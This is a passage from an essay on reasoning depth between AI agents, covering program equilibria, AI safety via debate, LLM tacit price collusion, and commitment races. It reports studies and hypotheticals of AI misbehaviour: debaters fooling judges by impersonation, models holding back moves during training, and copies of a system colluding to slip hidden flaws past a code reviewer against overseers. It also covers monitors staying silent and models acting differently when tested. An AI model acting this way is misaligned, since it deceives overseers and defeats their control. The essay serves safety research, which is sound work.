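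They then had agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds, and agents wrote a new program for each stage after they could see their opponent's previous one. In the first stage, the programs often inspected the opponent's code as they played. This soon became much less common, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond only to past moves.

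The agents still responded to each other between stages. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9 percent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In a second game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, one program simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing. It predicted only one step ahead, far less than the nested simulation in Oesterheld's program.

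With ten rounds in a stage, a program can reward and punish without reading any code, so the agents had little need for the more elaborate methods. A single-round prisoner's dilemma would test those methods better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also report that the agents reached approximate program equilibria. Their evidence comes from an evolutionary model in which agents compete under one of three prompts: maximise payoff, maximise payoff without exploiting others, or use deception. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive agents could form a stable population. But a real program equilibrium must hold against every program a player could submit, and this test covered only the programs that the three prompts produced.

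### What real agents can see of each other

Most AI agents now run on large neural networks, and it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what such a network will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that agents infer what an opponent's code means and respond to that, without requiring a proof. This is more practical, but an agent that infers wrongly can cooperate with a defector, which the proof-seeking program never does.

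An agent can simulate another by running its network, without understanding how the network works. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating the prompts that people give their agents as the programs. Two companies using the same public model could exchange prompts, and each agent could run the other's prompt before deciding. Each simulated agent would need the same tools and information it has in the real interaction, and each company would have to trust that the prompt it received was the one in use. Companies with opposed interests may not want to share anything. Oesterheld notes in the AXRP interview that a trading firm gains nothing by showing competitors how its program works.

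Agents more often have partial information, such as the name of the other agent's model or its answers to some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information can be worthless. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but takes any action she likes. Programs that don't randomize can then sustain only those equilibria of the original game in which neither player randomizes, so both players defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

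If an agent can tell test questions from the real interaction, it can answer every question cooperatively and then defect in the real interaction. Its answers would therefore give the other agent no reason to cooperate. Knowing that both agents run on the same model has a similar weakness if either owner can privately instruct its agent to defect.

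## Safety arguments that rest on how deeply AI systems model each other

Some AI safety plans work only if AI systems play well against each other, and some warnings rest on the assumption that they will cooperate with or threaten each other without any contact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven risk factors, such as unequal information and problems of commitment and trust. Reasoning depth is not among them, but arguments about all three kinds of failure rest on assumptions about it, often unstated.

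### Debate

People may be unable to check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, so that the judge would pick the honest system.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had foreseen the whole exchange, she would have opened with Bali. Foreseeing it takes roughly one step of reasoning per statement, but training over many debates could also teach her that Alaska loses, much as people reach equilibrium through practice. Irving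 and colleagues therefore rely on training to reach and maintain an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which both sides use their best arguments.

If one debater is weaker, a safety argument that assumes equilibrium play makes debate look safer than it is, because the stronger debater can defend a false answer whose flaw the weaker one misses. Debate can also fail when the debaters are equally capable. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows it isn't, but neither has time to find its factors. Alice splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell the judge which. Researchers call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument.

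In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give Bob a different task. He assigns a probability to each of Alice's claims, and she gains only if she can find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she can't locate the flaw either, she can't exploit it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can limit her average gain, using somewhat more computation than she does. But which Bob can do this depends on her strategy, so in effect he has to reason one step further than she does, and a Bob trained against an earlier Alice might lose to a later one.

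*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave the honest side a strategy that works against any opponent, but it required the debaters to write out the entire argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a conclusion, and names 66 that she says do. If most don't, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she names only 50, a single error could reverse the result, and she loses at once for relying on such a delicate argument. Her argument that a number is prime loses for the same reason, since a single factor would refute it.

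The claim Bob picks becomes the subject of the next round, and a human checks the final claim. If Bob has a one in four chance of success in each of three rounds, he exposes a lie in about one in 64 debates, so about 290 debates are enough to expose it with 99 percent probability. Checking every claim would take nearly a million human judgements.

Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is or how Alice thinks, and an honest Alice wins whatever Bob does. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both, so neither has to reason about the other, and honesty remains the best strategy even if one models the other more deeply. However, Alice also loses when she is right but has only delicate arguments.

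A dominant strategy is best only for a debater that wants to win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that simple debate assumes both sides will really argue against each other. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worry that a model could avoid certain strong moves during training, such as a counterargument it doesn't want people to know about, so that training never reinforces them. They suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further to see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. This tests for equilibrium without measuring how deeply either debater models the other, but the reward would stay the same if the opponent were also holding back.

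In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both sides of a debate on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, often by writing text that impersonated it. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent.

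This is good evidence that debate can help, but the researchers had to limit the length of the critic's objections to balance the two sides. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Later, neither side improved consistently against slightly earlier or later versions of the other. That suggests training had stabilized, but an opponent trained specifically to exploit either side might still have succeeded.

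More rounds of debate help less than the theory might suggest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference and that one independent critique gave most of the benefit. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only when they deliberately weakened the judge.

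The judge also limits what a debate can achieve, however deep its arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that reading a debate raised people's accuracy on questions with two possible answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

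### Tacit collusion

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high without an agreement. In the textbook explanation, each seller avoids undercutting the others because it expects them to retaliate. Experiments suggest that AI agents can collude while modeling each other very little, although an analyst might conclude from the textbook explanation that they must model each other in some depth.

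Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told language model agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation. Prices quickly rose well above the competitive level, and the same happened with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. When the researchers reset some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. This suggests that expectations about rivals affect pricing, but expecting rivals to match a price cut takes only one step of reasoning about them.

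In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used cheap models from four companies, with reasoning at the lowest available setting. Four sellers each had a cost of 1 per unit. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. If three sellers held at 2.05, the fourth could raise its profit for that period from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. Yet markets of four Claude agents earned 79 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring over competition, and markets of four Gemini agents earned 72 percent. DeepSeek agents earned 24 percent. GPT agents earned none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

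The agents didn't retaliate consistently either. In mixed markets with settled prices, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. The low reasoning setting makes long chains of reasoning an unlikely explanation, but the agents could still have been modelling each other, since they could write themselves short plans.

High prices are poor evidence of deep reasoning. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found tacit collusion with a model of only 7 billion parameters. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier learning programs that reached high prices although they stored too little history to encode a threat. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), a mathematical model with no channel for collusion still produces repeated periods of high prices.

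Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 to test whether unequal ability and other differences between agents disrupt collusion.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents | 22% |
| One with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
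| One language model, one simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |

The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Size is only a rough proxy for reasoning depth, but the result doesn't support the idea that customers are protected when sellers reason at different depths. Lee's Claude and Gemini markets show that having four sellers doesn't guarantee competition either. Assuming that sellers must reason deeply, or equally deeply, to collude leads to underestimating the risk in these markets.

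How a company connects a model to the market can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents could keep prices high when they saw the full record of rivals' prices and chose a new price each period. Agents moved towards competition when they saw summaries of their own profits and updated a range of prices only occasionally.

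An AI monitor might similarly learn not to report an AI agent's mistakes. The pricing experiments are weak evidence for this, because sellers profit from high prices every period, whereas a monitor would need some reward for staying silent.

### Cooperation without contact

AI systems might also cooperate without exchanging messages or observing each other's actions. The worry for safety is that copies of the same system could work together against the people who oversee them. Suppose one copy writes code and another reviews it. A hidden flaw gets through only if the first plants it and the second approves it. Success is worth 1 to each, and a copy that tries alone loses 2, the same payoffs as for the two generals facing a weak enemy.

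Unlike the generals, copies may not need messages to coordinate. Each should try if it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to do the same, and knowing that they are alike may make it that confident. Anyone who waits for signs of deep mutual modelling before worrying about copies will therefore underestimate the risk. But in practice the two may often choose differently, since one is instructed to write and the other to find faults.

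Cooperation is harder between different systems. Suppose two of them face a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and each will cooperate only if it predicts that the other's cooperation depends on its own. If only the deeper system can predict the other, the shallower system's choice doesn't depend on what the deeper one does. The deeper system can then defect without losing the other's cooperation. Programs that read each other's code can avoid this problem, but systems without contact can't read each other's code.

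This kind of cooperation is therefore less likely when systems model each other to different depths. Assuming unlimited depth overstates both the danger of a conspiracy between unrelated systems and the reliability of peaceful bargains between them.

### Commitment races

Understanding the other side was either useful or unnecessary in the cases so far, but *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that it can be a disadvantage. Suppose two AI systems, Ann and Bob, must divide 10 units and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Ann knows that Bob will predict her demand and choose the response that gets him the most units. She commits to demanding 8, so his best response is to accept 2. If she knew that Bob would never consider what she might do, she would also know that her commitment could not influence him.

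Each side therefore wants to commit early, before it can find a reason to yield by thinking about the other. If both commit to 8, both get nothing. The argument applies to what Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone maliciously created the options they face. An agent that refuses unfair demands on principle is harder to exploit, but it can still clash with the other side.

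Modeling others more deeply doesn't reliably help a system avoid conflict. If a level-0 system demands 8, demands alternate between 8 and 2 from level to level, as they do for the players dividing ten books. A level-2 system therefore also demands 8 and gets nothing when it meets a level-0 system, whereas a level-1 system would get 2. Anyone who assumes that more capable systems will avoid conflict because they understand each other better may therefore underestimate the risk.

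When the two sides have no contact, assuming unlimited depth could lead to the opposite error, exaggerating the pressure to commit early. An unseen commitment influences the other side only if that side can predict it in detail, which current systems may be unable to do. If the commitment is public, one step of modeling is enough. Kokotajlo described the post's claims as strong but "vaguely stated and weakly held". The argument rests on reasoning about hypothetical agents, not on experiments.

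*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligent system could protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the method might stop slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster. A compulsory delay before commitments become binding could also let both sides withdraw, though they might then race to exploit the delay.

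### Teams with too little mutual understanding

Inside a single organisation, the problem is often that agents model each other too little. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list six ways a team of language model agents can fail. One is "deficient theory of mind", in which an agent makes wrong assumptions about the others' knowledge, goals or future actions.

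For example, an agent that registers new employees might assume that the computer support agent will see the record and create an account, while the support agent waits for a request. If either agent correctly predicted what the other would do, the employee would get an account. An analyst who assumes that the agents understand each other perfectly would miss this problem and overestimate the team's safety.

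Making agents more similar doesn't always help. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents built on similar models may fail on the same inputs, and that agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. They recommend testing teams in stages, starting with simulations. They consider only agents under one organisation's control and focus more on unreliability than deception, so they say little about how a team would cope with a strategic opponent.

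### Three approaches to depth

A cautious analyst could assume that an AI system will reason as deeply as it needs to cause harm. The best argument for this assumption is that a safeguard that works against every opponent doesn't depend on an estimate of reasoning depth that the next model could prove wrong. Li and colleagues' debate protocol offers this kind of guarantee, although they don't present it as a position on reasoning depth. The assumption's main weakness is that the deepest reasoner isn't always the most dangerous opponent. Unlimited reasoners fail to coordinate in the email game where shallower ones succeed, and a system that commits without thinking can defeat one that thinks ahead. A worst-case analysis therefore has to cover every combination of depths, and few useful systems may pass it.

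Another approach is to estimate how common each depth is, as economists do with the cognitive hierarchy model. This gives definite predictions, such as how many firms will enter a market or what share of buyers will believe a false message. It also allows for a mixture of shallow and deep agents, unlike approaches that assume equilibrium or a single level for all agents. Several researchers have fitted models of this kind to the play of language models, but mainly to describe that play, not to defend the approach as a basis for safety.

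Its main weakness is that the estimates change with the game, the prompt and the model. Averages can also hide rare but important agents. With a tau of 1.5, fewer than 2 percent of agents are at level 5 or above, but a group of 100 independently drawn agents has about an 85 percent chance of including at least one. A hundred copies of one model are closer to a single draw, so perhaps all or none of them would reason that deeply.

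Researchers can also set aside levels of reasoning and study what agents learn to do. Keppo and colleagues take this approach to collusion, arguing that high prices harm customers whatever the reasoning behind them, and that regulators should judge "conduct, not cognition". Bichler and colleagues call for studying how behaviour changes over time instead of looking only for equilibria. The pricing results support this approach best, because models with little visible reasoning kept prices high, and changing the information they received could change the outcome.

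Its main weakness is that behaviour observed in one setting may not carry over to another, as the same pricing results show. Unless researchers understand something of why an agent acts as it does, they can't easily predict how it will respond to a new opponent or incentive. Recent models also model the evaluator, in that they often consider that they may be under test, so they may behave differently in use than in even a realistic trial.
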